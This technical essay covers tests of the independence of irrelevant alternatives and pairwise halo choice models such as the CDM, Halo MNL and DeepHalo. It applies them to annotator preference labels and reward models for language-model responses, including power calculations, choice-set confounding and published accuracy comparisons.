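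Comparing the screen that adds a flawed copy of A with the screen that adds a flawed copy of B, instead of comparing either with the pair, can reduce the number of labels needed. If each copy helps its original by the same amount, the log-odds on the two screens differ by 0.77, and the comparison takes about 120 labels per screen. However, it cannot show which copy had the effect.

In the worked example, A's share also rises from 60 to 66 percent, which a mixture of logits could not produce. But testing for this rise takes about 1,010 labels per screen, more than twice as many as testing the log-odds.

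The developer can spread the same total number of labels across many prompts, such as ten labels per screen on each of 48 prompts, as long as the odds are compared within each prompt before the results are combined. If each annotator labels many prompts, the margin of error should reflect the number of annotators as well as the number of labels, because one person's choices tend to be similar.

A developer needs a much larger sample to measure violations in general, without planting particular responses. Corrêa and colleagues simulated 100 groups of five questions with 30 answers per question, or 15,000 answers. They added random changes to the options' scores from one question to the next. On average, their goodness-of-fit test reached significance once these changes had a standard deviation of about 0.2, and their Bayesian test did so at about 0.3.

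For a single planned comparison, a developer can calculate the p-value without approximate formulas. If IIA holds, then among annotators who chose A or B, the choice between the two does not depend on which screen they saw. The developer can set aside the other labels and repeatedly shuffle the screens among the remaining labels within each prompt. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

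### Tests that use a single choice set

Economists often have a survey in which everyone had the same options, such as car, bus and train. In 1977, McFadden, Train and Tye proposed a way to test IIA with such data, without offering anyone a smaller set of options. The analyst fits a logit in which utility depends on features such as price and travel time, then discards everyone who took the train and refits the model to the remaining choices between car and bus. If IIA holds, the train has no effect on the odds between car and bus, so both fits should give price about the same weight.

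McFadden, Train and Tye compared how well the two sets of estimates explained the car and bus choices. But the same people contributed to both fits, which made the estimates more alike than the theory behind the test assumed. Joel Horowitz used separate halves of the sample for the two fits, but this made the test reject IIA too often. Small and Hsiao removed the bias by using a weighted average of estimates from both halves. Hausman and McFadden instead compared the estimated weights directly, relative to the expected variance of their difference.

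*A Monte Carlo Study of Tests for the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives Property* (Fry and Harris, 1993) tried these tests on simulated choices among three options. The table shows the results for samples of 1,000 people, and the ranges cover the results of dropping each of the three options. At the 5 percent level, a sound test should reject IIA in 5 percent of samples when IIA is true. For the last column, Fry and Harris gave two options correlated noise, as near-duplicates might have, and adjusted each test so that its false-rejection rate was 5 percent.

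| Test | Rejections when IIA was true | Rejections when two options were correlated |
|---|---|---|
| McFadden-Train-Tye | 0% | 18–71% |
| Horowitz | 26–27% | 4–6% |
| Small-Hsiao | 5–6% | 6–7% |
| Hausman-McFadden | 8–9% | 0–13% |

The Small-Hsiao test falsely rejected IIA at about the intended rate, but it detected the correlation barely more often than that. The McFadden-Train-Tye test detected the correlation 71 percent of the time when the analyst dropped the option outside the correlated pair, but only with the adjustment. Without the adjustment, the test never rejected IIA in the simulations where it held, even at the 10 percent level.

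The Hausman-McFadden statistic often came out negative, which is impossible under its theoretical distribution. *Testing for IIA with the Hausman-McFadden Test* (2011) attributes this to an incorrect variance formula and reports that the corrected statistic behaves well even in small samples. However, Cheng and Long (2007), in *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model*, had already judged tests that drop options "unsatisfactory for applied work" after finding in further simulations that the false-rejection rates depended on the structure of the explanatory variables.

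*New Misspecification Tests for Multinomial Logit Models* (Fok and Paap, 2019) introduces a better test for the same kind of data. For each pair of options, the test uses the people who chose one of the two, and it checks whether a single set of weights can explain the choices across all pairs. In simulations of a nested logit, where similar options share part of their noise, the new test detected the violation 64 percent of the time with 400 observations, compared with 10 percent for Hausman-McFadden and 6 percent for Small-Hsiao. Its false-rejection rate was also close to 5 percent.

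All these tests rely on an assumption about how utility depends on features, and for preference labels this limitation matters more than their error rates. Suppose 66, 30 and 4 people choose A, B and C from a single screen, and each response has its own free reward. The fitted reward gap between A and B is $\ln(66/30)$ whether or not the analyst discards the four people who chose C, so comparing the two fits cannot reveal a violation. Adding an assumption about features allows the fits to differ, but a rejection may then simply mean that this assumption is wrong. To learn whether C affects the odds between A and B, a developer has to show some annotators a screen without C.

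### Comparing the logit with a halo model

When the labels do come from several choice sets, a developer can fit a logit and a halo model to all of them and ask whether the halo terms improve the fit by more than chance would. Seshadri and colleagues used this likelihood-ratio test with the CDM. If $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, the test statistic is

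$$D=2(\ell_{\text{CDM}}-\ell_{\text{logit}}).$$

If IIA holds and the sample is large, $D$ follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of extra parameters in the CDM. For $n$ responses, that number is

$$[n(n-1)-1]-(n-1)=n(n-2),$$

provided the choice sets identify all of them. This gives 3 degrees of freedom for three responses, 8 for four and 63 for nine.

The earlier power example has only two choice sets, so the labels can determine just one extra parameter. With 480 labels per screen and results exactly as predicted, $D$ would be 7.9, well above the 5 percent threshold of 3.84 for one degree of freedom. If the same evidence were used to test all eight extra parameters for four responses at once, the threshold would be 15.5, and the chance of detecting the violation would fall from 80 percent to about 46 percent. A developer who suspects a particular effect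 should therefore test only the halo terms for that effect.

Seshadri and colleagues checked the test on simulated choices among six options, using 1,000 growing datasets for each type of simulation. When IIA held, the test rejected it slightly less than 5 percent of the time. When IIA was false, the test almost always rejected it, even with fairly small samples.

They also tested the logit against the universal logit, and that test rejected IIA far too often in small and medium samples even when IIA was true. With six options and all possible choice sets, the universal logit has 124 more parameters than the logit, while the CDM has 24 more. The test's chi-squared approximation is accurate only if each choice set has many labels. With few labels, the universal logit fits the noise in every set.

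The test can wrongly reject IIA when labels are sparse. Suppose annotators compare 15 equally good responses in all 105 possible pairs, with one label per pair. The universal logit can give every observed choice a probability of 1, but the ordinary logit can do little better than one half. The test statistic would be around 130, above the 5 percent threshold of 114, so a developer would usually reject IIA even though every choice was a coin flip. With labels this sparse, the developer can find the correct threshold by simulating many datasets from the fitted logit.

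### The cost of a fully general test

The CDM test needs fewer parameters because it checks only for pairwise effects. It could miss cases where a response becomes more attractive only when two particular others are both present. A test for every possible violation would cover these cases, but Seshadri and Ugander proved that such a test needs a very large number of samples.

The number of labels needed for a reliable test grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, apart from a factor that depends on how the choice sets overlap. Here $d$ is the sum of the number of responses in each choice set where a violation would count. This bound applies to the violations that are hardest to detect. For example, annotators might follow a logit model on every screen except one, and a test with no labels from that screen could not detect the violation.

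If the test covers all subsets of $n$ responses, $d$ is $n2^{n-1}$. Going from 10 responses to 20 then multiplies $\sqrt{d}$ by about 45, and the number of labels needed grows exponentially with $n$. If the test covers only pairs, the same increase multiplies $\sqrt{d}$ by about 2. These are minimum rates of growth, and Seshadri and Ugander did not provide a test that achieves them. Classical chi-squared tests need a number of labels proportional to $d$ itself.

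An experimenter with few labels might compare A with B, B with C and so on, until the last response is compared with A. The minimum number of labels needed for this single loop does not grow with the number of responses. But the test would only extend the product rule to a longer cycle, and would not show whether adding a third response changes the preference between two others. A developer who plans to show annotators two to four responses at a time would do better to test sets of those sizes and ignore violations that could occur only in larger sets. The developer has to choose the sets before collecting labels, because the result does not cover sets chosen in response to earlier data.

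### When different people see different choice sets

If different kinds of people saw different screens, even a very small p-value cannot show that the options influenced the choices. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) gives an example in which a quarter of the population are cat people and the rest are dog people. Cat people choose a dog a quarter of the time, and dog people choose one three quarters of the time. Nobody's preference between cats and dogs changes when a fish is also available.

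However, three quarters of the cat people see only a cat and a dog, while three quarters of the dog people see the fish as well. In a sample of 160 people, the numbers would be:

| | Cat and dog | Cat, dog and fish |
|---|---|---|
| Cat people | 30 | 10 |
| Dog people | 30 | 90 |
| Share choosing the dog | 50% | 70% |

The fish seems to make the dog more popular, although everyone ignores the fish. A halo model would learn a positive term for this apparent effect, and the term would improve predictions for new people who received their choice sets in the same way. The term would make predictions worse if the developer assigned the sets at random, because the dog's share would then be 62.5 percent on both screens.

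Tomlinson and colleagues prove that if choice sets depend on the chooser, a mixture of logits can produce any pattern of choice probabilities, including a rise in share like the dog's. No test can distinguish this confounding from a real context effect without information about the people or how they received their choice sets.

IIA also fails in real choice data. Seshadri and colleagues rejected it with a p-value of $10^{-7}$ using San Francisco transport surveys, which record how people travelled to work and to shops. Tomlinson and colleagues repeated the comparison with and without information about the travellers. They did the same with Expedia hotel bookings, using a different context model based on the hotels' features.

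| Data | Gain in log-likelihood from context terms | Gain after including personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Trips to work | 85 | 20 (p = 0.08) |
| Shopping trips | 96 | 29 (p = 0.36) |
| Hotel bookings | 2,345 | 2,294 (p < 10⁻¹⁰) |

Most of the apparent context effect in the transport data disappeared, probably because of how the choice sets were constructed. The people who prepared the data inferred each traveller's options from the survey answers. They included walking if the destination was less than four miles away, and driving if the traveller had a licence and the household had a car. People without a car may differ from drivers in many ways that affect the choice between bus and train, so the odds of choosing one over the other could vary with whether driving was available, even if its availability had no effect on anyone's preference between the two.

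The hotel result is harder to interpret. The context terms remained useful, but the personal information consisted of details such as length of stay and number of children, which cannot fully describe someone's taste in hotels.

Regression control corrects for confounding by including information about each person in the utilities. It works if the information captures the relevant differences in taste and the model has the right form. Another method, inverse probability weighting, models how people came to see their choice sets and weights each choice by one over the probability that a person of that kind would see that set. In the pet example, cat people who saw the pair get a weight of $1/(3/4)=4/3$, and dog people who saw it get a weight of 4. Their weighted numbers are 40 and 120, which restores the true ratio of 1 to 3. The same calculation for the screen with the fish also gives 40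 and 120, so the dog's share becomes 62.5 percent on both screens.

Weighting requires the analyst to know everything about people that affected both their choice set and their preferences. This is more realistic when software selected the options, as on Expedia, than when people found them by browsing. After Tomlinson and colleagues applied weights to the hotel data, high prices appeared to deter customers much less. A likely reason is that the site had shown people hotels that already suited them, so they chose among them by price. The apparent context effects of price also shrank but did not vanish. An analyst can combine weighting with regression control to protect against errors in either model, but this makes the estimates noisier.

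Neither method can help if some people had no chance of seeing a particular choice set. If every cat person had seen only the pair, we could not use weights to estimate what cat people would choose when a fish was also shown.

Preference data has the same weakness whenever annotators influence what they see. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) compares the responses on a screen to a medical treatment and the label to its outcome, with the prompt as a possible confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that annotators have often written the prompts they judge responses to. In their example, medical experts ask about specialised topics, receive technical answers, and like technical detail more than other users do. The labels on technical answers then come mostly from people who favour them.

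The same thing can happen with choice sets if users decide which models to compare. Suppose people who like thorough answers often add a third model known for long answers. The more thorough of the other two models would then beat the less thorough one more often on screens with three models than on screens with only those two, even if the third answer didn't change anyone's preference between them. A platform that sends difficult prompts to experts, and shows experts more responses at a time, would create a similar pattern.

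A platform can prevent this and still use prompts written by users. After a user submits a prompt, the software can choose the models and the number of responses at random. If the platform wants to show some users larger choice sets, it can still leave part of the decision to chance and store the probability it used. The developer would then know the correct weights and would not have to estimate them from the user data the platform recorded.

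## Writing and fitting a model with pairwise interaction terms

A developer whose labels fail these tests could fit the universal logit, which can match any choice probabilities but predicts nothing about choice sets that annotators have not seen. A pairwise-interaction logit is a compromise between the universal logit and the ordinary one. We derive it by splitting the universal logit's utilities into parts and discarding most of them.

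### Expanding the utility

Let $u_i(S)$ be the utility of response $i$ in the choice set $S$. Whatever these utilities are, we can write them as

$$u_i(S)=v_i+\sum_{j}h_{ij}+\sum_{\{j,k\}}h_{i,jk}+\cdots$$

where the sums run over the other responses in $S$. The base value $v_i$ is the same in every choice set, and $h_{ij}$ is the halo term that $j$ adds to $i$. The next term, $h_{i,jk}$, is what $j$ and $k$ add when both are present, beyond their separate halo terms. The series continues up to the joint effect of all the other responses. Richard Batsell and John Polking introduced such an expansion in 1985 to model the market shares of competing products. They expanded the log-odds between products, whereas Seshadri and colleagues expanded the utilities themselves.

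Each interaction term equals the total utility minus the terms for smaller sets of options. Suppose "dog" is always shown and has a utility of 0, and cat lovers divide evenly among whichever of "cat", "feline" and "kitty" are shown. When either "feline" or "kitty" is shown with "cat", the utility of "cat" is $-\ln 2$, or −0.69, so "feline" and "kitty" each have a halo term of −0.69 on "cat". When both are shown, the utility of "cat" is $-\ln 3$, or −1.10. The two halo terms sum to −1.39, so the joint effect of "feline" and "kitty" is +0.29.

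A pairwise-interaction logit keeps the base values and halo terms but drops all higher-order terms. Without the +0.29 term, it gives each of the three cat words an exponentiated value of 1/4 and predicts that 57 percent of people will choose "dog". The true share is 50 percent, and an ordinary logit with equal rewards predicts 25 percent. The halo terms reduce the error from 25 percentage points to 7, though they overcorrect.

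### How many numbers each model needs

A choice set of $k$ responses provides $k-1$ independent log-odds. Adding these up over all the choice sets that $n$ responses can form gives the number of free parameters in the universal logit:

| Responses | Logit, $n-1$ | Pairwise (CDM), $n(n-1)-1$ | Universal logit, $(n-2)2^{n-1}+1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| 9 | 8 | 71 | 1,793 |
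| 20 | 19 | 379 | 9,437,185 |

With three responses, the pairwise model has as many parameters as the universal logit, so it can fit any result. Seshadri and colleagues give an extreme example in which A gets 80 percent of choices when shown with both B and C, but loses 89 to 11 when shown with either one alone. A pairwise model reproduces this exactly if A raises the utilities of B and C by 2.09 each, and B and C lower each other's by 4.17.

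An experiment with three options therefore can't refute the pairwise model, and most decoy and compromise experiments have only three. With three options, halo terms can fit even the compromise effect, which *DeepHalo* describes as a joint effect of the two extreme options on the middle one.

Four responses, A to D, are enough to test the pairwise model. With that many, it has six fewer parameters than the universal logit, so it makes six predictions that could fail. For example, it predicts that adding D changes the log-odds of A against B by the same amount whether or not C is shown. To check this, a developer needs labels from the choice sets AB, ABC, ABD and ABCD.

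### Terms for presence and terms for absence

*DeepHalo* borrows an invented example from Batsell and Polking that shows how the main versions of the model are related. People choose among two colas, Pepsi and Coke, and two lemon-lime drinks, 7-Up and Sprite. When both kinds are available, half the people want a cola and half want a lemon-lime drink. Those who want a cola take Pepsi over Coke 98 percent of the time, and those who want a lemon-lime drink take 7-Up over Sprite 90 percent of the time. If only one drink of a kind is available, everyone who wants that kind takes it.

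Four halo terms reproduce the shares in all 11 possible choice sets. The base values are all zero, and each drink lowers only the utility of its closest rival. Pepsi, for example, lowers Coke's utility by 3.91, which is $-\ln 0.02$.

Yousefi Maragheh, Chronopoulou and Davis (2018), in *A Customer Choice Model with HALO Effect*, introduced the Halo MNL, which starts from the opposite end. Its base value $\mu_i$ is the utility of option $i$ when every option is available, and its other terms measure what changes when an option is missing:

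$$u_i(S)=\mu_i+\sum_{j\notin S}\alpha_{ji}.$$

Here $\alpha_{ji}$ is the effect of the absence of $j$ on $i$. To convert from one form to the other, reverse the sign of each halo term and add all of an option's halo terms to its base value:

$$\alpha_{ji}=-h_{ij},\qquad \mu_i=v_i+\sum_{j\neq i}h_{ij}.$$

| Drink | Base value, presence form | Effect of rival's presence | Base value, absence form | Effect of rival's absence |
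|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepsi | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Coke | 0 | −3.91 | −3.91 | +3.91 |
| 7-Up | 0 | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| Sprite | 0 | −2.30 | −2.30 | +2.30 |

Both forms predict the same choices, but Coke's base value is level with Pepsi's in one form and far below it in the other.

The CDM, which has no separate base values, also measures presences. It combines each halo term with the base value of the option that causes it:

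$$u_i(S)=\sum_{j\in S,\,j\neq i}w_{ij},\qquad w_{ij}=h_{ij}-v_j.$$

This makes the individual numbers hard to interpret. If IIA holds and every halo term is zero, $w_{ij}$ equals $-v_j$, so a good response appears to lower the utility of all the others.

Even when the base values are separate, the data cannot determine the sign of a single halo term. Raising Pepsi's base value and each halo term it adds to the other three drinks by 1.30 leaves every probability unchanged. After this change, Pepsi lowers Coke's utility by only 2.61 and seems to improve 7-Up and Sprite. When Seshadri and colleagues separate the base values, they use this convention by requiring the halo terms that an option adds to the others to sum to zero. Before and after the change, Pepsi changes Coke's utility relative to 7-Up's by −3.91. A developer should report such differences rather than individual terms.

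### Estimating the terms

The Halo MNL has a simple solution for an experimental design in which some people see all the options and others see all but one, with each option left out for some of them. The design also needs an outside option that is always available, such as buying nothing, whose utility the model fixes at zero. On a labelling screen, a "neither" button could be the outside option.

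Suppose 200 annotators see A, B and C, and 90 choose A, 45 choose B, 45 choose C and 20 press "neither". Then $\mu_B=\ln(45/20)=0.81$. Another 200 see only A and B, and 90 choose A, 90 choose B and 20 press "neither". The log-odds of B against "neither" are now $\ln(90/20)=1.50$, so removing C adds 0.69 to B's utility. The same calculation for A gives zero, because C took choices only from B.

This design is less useful for predicting choices on small screens after testing large ones. With nine responses, predicting B's utility on a two-response screen means adding seven absence terms to $\mu_B$. Each absence term is a difference from the same $\mu_B$, so any error in $\mu_B$ accumulates. If all measured log-odds are equally precise, the prediction's standard error is about 6.6 times that of a single measurement. A developer who mostly needs to predict choices between two or three responses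 should collect labels on screens of about that size.

For other designs, the developer minimises the cross-entropy loss numerically. The loss is convex in the parameters of the CDM, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. Seshadri and colleagues prove that, if the choice sets identify the model, the expected squared error falls at least as fast as the number of parameters divided by the number of labels. They used Adam, a standard gradient method, and started each search from the fitted logit.

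Most developers will also need a penalty on large parameters, and it matters which parameters they penalise. If all the labels come from pairs and the developer penalises the squares of the CDM's parameters, each $w_{ij}$ becomes half the log-odds of $i$ against $j$. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that this may be the best one can hope for from pairs alone. However, it creates context effects even when the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Suppose the reward gap between two responses is $r_i-r_j$. In a choice set of $k$ responses, the penalised CDM predicts log-odds of

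$$\frac{k}{2}(r_i-r_j).$$

If annotators prefer A to B by 2 to 1 when only those two responses are shown, the model predicts about 2.8 to 1 when three are shown and 23 to 1 when nine are shown, although the labels provide no evidence for either prediction.

Keeping the base values separate and penalising only the halo terms solves this. If the pairwise labels follow Bradley-Terry, the base values can then fit them without incurring a penalty, so the halo terms stay at zero and the model predicts 2 to 1 on every screen. When the labels show context effects, a penalty on squared halo terms leads to the same convention as before, that the terms each option adds to the others sum to zero. Software would therefore report that Pepsi improves Sprite, although the people in the example simply choose Pepsi over Coke.

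### Vectors instead of a table

When there are many options, Seshadri and colleagues replace the table of parameters with two short vectors per option, as the blade-chest model does for pairs. The target vector $t_i$ describes how other options affect option $i$, the context vector $c_j$ describes how option $j$ affects other options, and the dot product $t_i\cdot c_j$ replaces $w_{ij}$.

Two dimensions are enough to describe the interactions among any number of dog words and cat words. Each cat word has the target vector $(1,0)$ and the context vector $(-0.69,0)$, and each dog word has $(0,1)$ and $(0,-0.69)$. Two words for the same animal lower each other's utility by 0.69, and words for different animals have no effect on each other. For 100 words, the vectors contain 400 numbers, compared with 9,900 separate halo terms.

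Seshadri and colleagues tried the method on data from people who saw three nature photographs at a time and picked the one least like the other two. The data covered 120 photographs but only 3,355 choices, far too few for the full CDM's 14,279 parameters. Using two-dimensional vectors reduced the number of parameters to 480. For most photographs, the dot product of their own target and context vectors was negative, so adding a copy of a photograph would make the original less likely to be chosen, as one would expect when the task is to pick the odd one out. However, all the choice sets had three photographs, so the vectors partly depended on the penalty.

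*Modeling Choice via Self-Attention* (Ko and Li, 2023) combines such vectors with a separate base value for each option. It proves that the number of choices needed to estimate the full Halo MNL grows with the square of the number of options. For the paper's low-rank version, a number roughly proportional to the number of options times the length of the vectors can be enough. This guarantee assumes that the choice sets are sufficiently random. It shows only that a good solution exists, and fitting could end at a worse one because the loss is no longer convex.

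Ko and Li also showed that their model is equivalent to a single self-attention head, the component that a transformer uses to combine information from different words. The target vectors act as the head's queries and the context vectors as its keys. The only difference is that their model omits the softmax that attention usually applies to the dot products.

### Responses that no annotator has seen

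All these models learn separate parameters for each option. That works for drinks or hotel rooms, which customers choose among repeatedly, but a language model writes new responses to every prompt. A model for AI responses therefore has to calculate the halo terms from the responses' features.

Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, introduced the linear context logit, in which the other options change how much each feature matters. If $x_i$ is a list of option $i$'s features and $\bar{x}_S$ is the average over the choice set, the utility is

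$$u_i(S)=(\theta+A\bar{x}_S)\cdot x_i.$$

The vector $\theta$ contains the ordinary weights of the features, and the matrix $A$ describes how those weights change with the average features of the responses shown. Suppose length is the only feature, measured in hundreds of words, with $\theta=0.5$ and $A=-0.1$. Each extra hundred words adds 0.3 to a response's utility when the average length is 200 words, but subtracts 0.1 when the average is 600. Annotators would then favour the longer of two short responses but the shorter of two long ones.

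The model has $d^2+d$ parameters for $d$ features, regardless of the number of options, and its loss is convex. Tomlinson and Benson suggest a penalty that sets many entries of $A$ to zero, or a low-rank $A$ if there are many features. In sushi data, they found that people who were offered oilier options were more averse to oiliness. But they note that such results are correlations, so choice-set confounding could explain them.

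A neural network can replace the linear formula. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) describes one design, FETA ("first evaluate then aggregate"). One function gives each option a base score, another scores the effect of each other option on it, and the model adds the average of these effects to the base score. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018) contrasts this with FATE ("first aggregate then evaluate"), which combines the whole choice set into a single representative before scoring each option. FATE can represent effects that depend on several options at once, but it doesn't separate them from pairwise effects.

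FETA and the linear context logit average the effects of other options, while the Halo MNL and the CDM add them up. The difference matters when screens vary in size. The table shows the predicted share of "dog" when only the number of near-duplicate cat words changes. The halo terms are those that fit the screen with two cat words.

| Cat words on the screen | Actual share | Logit with equal rewards | Halo terms added up | Halo terms averaged |
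|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 57% | 46% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% | 67% | 41% |
| 8 | 50% | 11% | 94% | 30% |

When there are many near-duplicates, summing the interaction terms corrects too much and averaging them corrects too little. With averaging, the model is also no longer strictly pairwise. Adding C to the screen reduces D's weight in the average, so D's effect on the odds between A and B depends on whether C is shown.

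### DeepHalo, layer by layer

*DeepHalo*, a neural network presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, lets the developer choose how many options can interact at once. It first turns the features of each option $i$ into a vector $z_i^0$, using the same small network for all of them. Each later layer then does two things. It averages the options' current vectors into a single vector, $a^{l-1}$, and multiplies this by a matrix to get $H$ numbers that summarise the choice set:

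$$g^{\,l}=W^{l}a^{\,l-1}.$$

It then uses these numbers to update every option:

$$z_i^{\,l}=z_i^{\,l-1}+\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}g_h^{\,l}\,\phi_h^{\,l}(z_i^0).$$

The matrix $W^l$, the small networks $\phi_h^l$ and the vector $\beta$ are learned. After the last layer, $L$, the utility is $\beta\cdot z_i^L$, and a softmax turns the utilities into choice probabilities.

With one layer, the utility is

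$$u_i(S)=\beta\cdot z_i^0+\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(W^1z_k^0\big)_h\,\big(\beta\cdot\phi_h^1(z_i^0)\big).$$

The first part depends only on option $i$. The second is the sum, over every option $k$, of the dot product of a vector calculated from $k$ and a vector calculated from $i$. These are the $H$-dimensional context and target vectors again, but a network now calculates them from features. The sum also includes $i$ itself, which slightly changes $i$'s base value as the choice set grows.

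The second layer averages vectors that contain these pairwise effects, so its summary includes the effect of $m$ on $k$. Multiplying this summary by $\phi_h^2(z_i^0)$ produces terms that depend on $i$, $k$ and $m$ together. Each further layer adds only one more option to the interaction, because the $\phi$ networks always use the original vector $z_i^0$, which contains no information about the other options. The number of layers therefore sets the highest order of interaction, apart from the effect of averaging.

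Representing every interaction among nine responses would take eight such layers. Another version of the network squares the vectors before combining them, which doubles the order with each layer after the first, so four layers are enough. To test this version, the researchers generated random choice probabilities for sets of 15 options, which can contain interactions of up to order 14, and compared networks with about 500,000 parameters each. The typical error in the fitted probabilities was 0.042 with three layers, 0.016 with four and 0.014 with five, which can represent interactions of up to order 16. Adding more layers barely reduced the error further.

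Papers count interaction orders differently. *DeepHalo* calls the effect of a single other option first-order, but Seshadri and colleagues call it second-order because they count the base value as the first.

Fitting an unrestricted network and removing the higher-order effects afterwards can work badly. In one experiment, the simulated data had interactions of at most order two. An unrestricted network had a loss of 0.091 with all its interactions, but removing those above order two raised its loss to 0.764, because the network had learned high-order and low-order effects that partly cancelled out. A DeepHalo model limited to order two from the start had a loss of 0.092.

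### A recipe for a language-model reward model

For AI responses, a developer can combine these ideas with an ordinary reward model:

1. Run the language model once for each response, with the prompt and that response as input. Small extra layers convert its final internal state into a reward $r_i$, a target vector $t_i$ and a context vector $c_i$.
2. Calculate each response's utility by adding its interactions with the other responses on the screen to its reward:

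$$u_i(S)=r_i+\sum_{j\in S,\,j\neq i}t_i\cdot c_j.$$

3. Apply a softmax to the utilities and calculate the cross-entropy loss for the response that the annotator chose.
4. Add a penalty, $\lambda$ times the average of $(t_i\cdot c_j)^2$, and train all the parts together.

Scoring four responses takes four runs of the language model and 12 dot products, so the interactions add almost no computation. The model sums the interactions, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the responses. If annotators favour certain positions on the screen, the developer can add a number for each position to the utility of the response shown there.

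A very large $\lambda$ turns the model back into a multinomial logit. The developer can choose $\lambda$ by testing several values on labels for prompts not used in training. The developer can use the same comparison to decide whether to add up the interactions or average them, provided the labels come from screens of different sizes. Different screen sizes are also needed to identify the halo terms.

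It makes sense to start from a trained logit reward model with the interactions at zero. Setting the target vectors to zero and the context vectors to small random values achieves this. If both started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other.

### What has been tried on preference data

Researchers have tested the first two steps on pairs. For two responses, the recipe gives log-odds of

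$$r_i-r_j+t_i\cdot c_j-t_j\cdot c_i.$$

Huang and colleagues' model, which adds a reward to a cyclic score, has the same form. Restricting the interaction to dot products need not limit what it can represent, since Zhang and colleagues proved that vectors with $2k$ coordinates can reproduce any pairwise log-odds among $k$ responses. Their model also adjusts the strength of the interactions to the prompt, as *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

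Huang and colleagues limit the rewards to a fixed range and give every vector a length of one, but they do not penalise the interactions. They also assume that the vectors average to zero, so that the interactions contain no overall ranking of the responses. Fixing the length does not guarantee that average, and if the vectors share a common direction, part of the ranking can move from the reward into the interactions. Penalising the interactions but not the rewards would discourage this.

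Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, tested the third step on larger choice sets. Their reward model reads the prompt and all the responses in one sequence, scores each response and applies a softmax to the scores. They trained it on 436,000 preference samples, mostly about images and video, and 35 percent of them had more than two ranked responses. Each score can depend on the other responses, but the model does not separate pairwise effects from higher-order ones.

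Another limitation is that the model reads from left to right, so each response's score depends only on that response and the ones before it. With three responses, the odds between the first two are the same whatever the third is. The model can represent a decoy's effect on the odds between two other responses only if the decoy comes before at least one of them. Yang and colleagues shuffled the responses during training, which prevents a fixed preference for one position but does not remove the dependence on order. The sum in the recipe treats all positions alike, so it does not have this limitation.

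Reading the responses together instead of scoring each one separately raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 54.0 to 64.8 percent with one base model and from 63.0 to 65.1 percent with another. These gains could arise even if annotators judged each response on its own. For example, a model can learn that when three of four responses give the same answer to a question about a picture, a fourth that differs is probably wrong. The recipe's interaction terms could pick up the same kind of evidence, so better predictions alone would not prove that they measure context effects.

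None of these experiments fitted separate, penalised halo terms to AI responses on screens showing different numbers of options. *DeepHalo* mentions aligning language models as a use for choice models, but its tests on real data used hotel bookings and travel choices.

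## How much of the error pairwise terms remove

The published comparisons of halo models with the logit use data on travel choices, hotel bookings and photographs. The gain in predictive accuracy from pairwise terms could be quite different for labels on AI responses.

### Travel choices

*DeepHalo* tests three kinds of model on held-out choices. The table gives the average cross-entropy loss per choice (lower is better). The pairwise model is a version of the Halo MNL. The DeepHalo networks have four or five layers, so they can also represent joint effects of several options.

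| Data | Test choices | Logit | Pairwise model | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping trips | about 316 | 1.726 | 1.569 | 1.526 |
| Trips to work | about 503 | 0.948 | 0.816 | 0.807 |
| Hotel bookings | 465 | 0.774 | 0.756 | 0.748 |

On shopping trips, the pairwise model typically gave the traveller's actual choice a probability 17 percent higher than the logit did. Across the three datasets, the pairwise model achieved 79, 93 and 70 percent of DeepHalo's improvement over the logit.

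These percentages probably overstate how much the halo terms help. Tomlinson and colleagues reported that the CDM raised log-likelihood by 85 and 96 on the same two surveys, which is only 0.017 per trip to work and 0.030 per shopping trip. The p-value of $10^{-7}$ that Seshadri and colleagues obtained implies an even smaller gain. In *DeepHalo*, the gap between the logit and the pairwise model on the training data is 0.131 for trips to work and 0.161 for shopping trips, five to eight times the gains that Tomlinson and colleagues found.

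The pairwise model's losses look normal, because the CDM of Seshadri and colleagues had similar held-out losses of 0.808 for trips to work and 1.540 for shopping trips. The logit in *DeepHalo* therefore probably fell short of its best fit, although the teams may also have prepared the data differently. A fully fitted logit would have losses of around 0.83 for trips to work and 1.60 for shopping trips. Compared with that logit, pairwise terms achieved roughly 60 and 40 percent of DeepHalo's improvement.

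Even this smaller gain may partly reflect choice-set confounding, since most of it disappeared when Tomlinson and colleagues added information about the travellers. Testing on held-out choices does not rule this out. In their simulations, stronger confounding improved the CDM's predictions for held-out people whose options were assigned in the same way as in the training data, but worsened its predictions for randomly assigned choice sets.

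### Hotels and photographs

*DeepHalo* uses data from one of five hotels, chosen because context effects were more pronounced there, so the gain of 0.018 is probably larger than it would be at a typical hotel.

Yousefi Maragheh and colleagues studied another hotel from the same collection, with nine room types. On their test data, the Halo MNL had a log-likelihood of −301.3, compared with −304.4 for the logit. When they fitted both models to the full dataset, the Halo MNL's log-likelihood was 67.8 higher. If that advantage had carried over to new choices, the gain on the test data would have been about 16, not 3. Most of the apparent improvement was therefore probably overfitting.

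They also compared the models using two scores that penalise extra parameters, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the stricter Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The halo model did better on both for the full dataset. However, the published scores for that dataset imply that the halo model had only 10 parameters, while those for the test data imply 32. With 32 parameters, the halo model would still have the better AIC on the full dataset, but the logit would have the better BIC.

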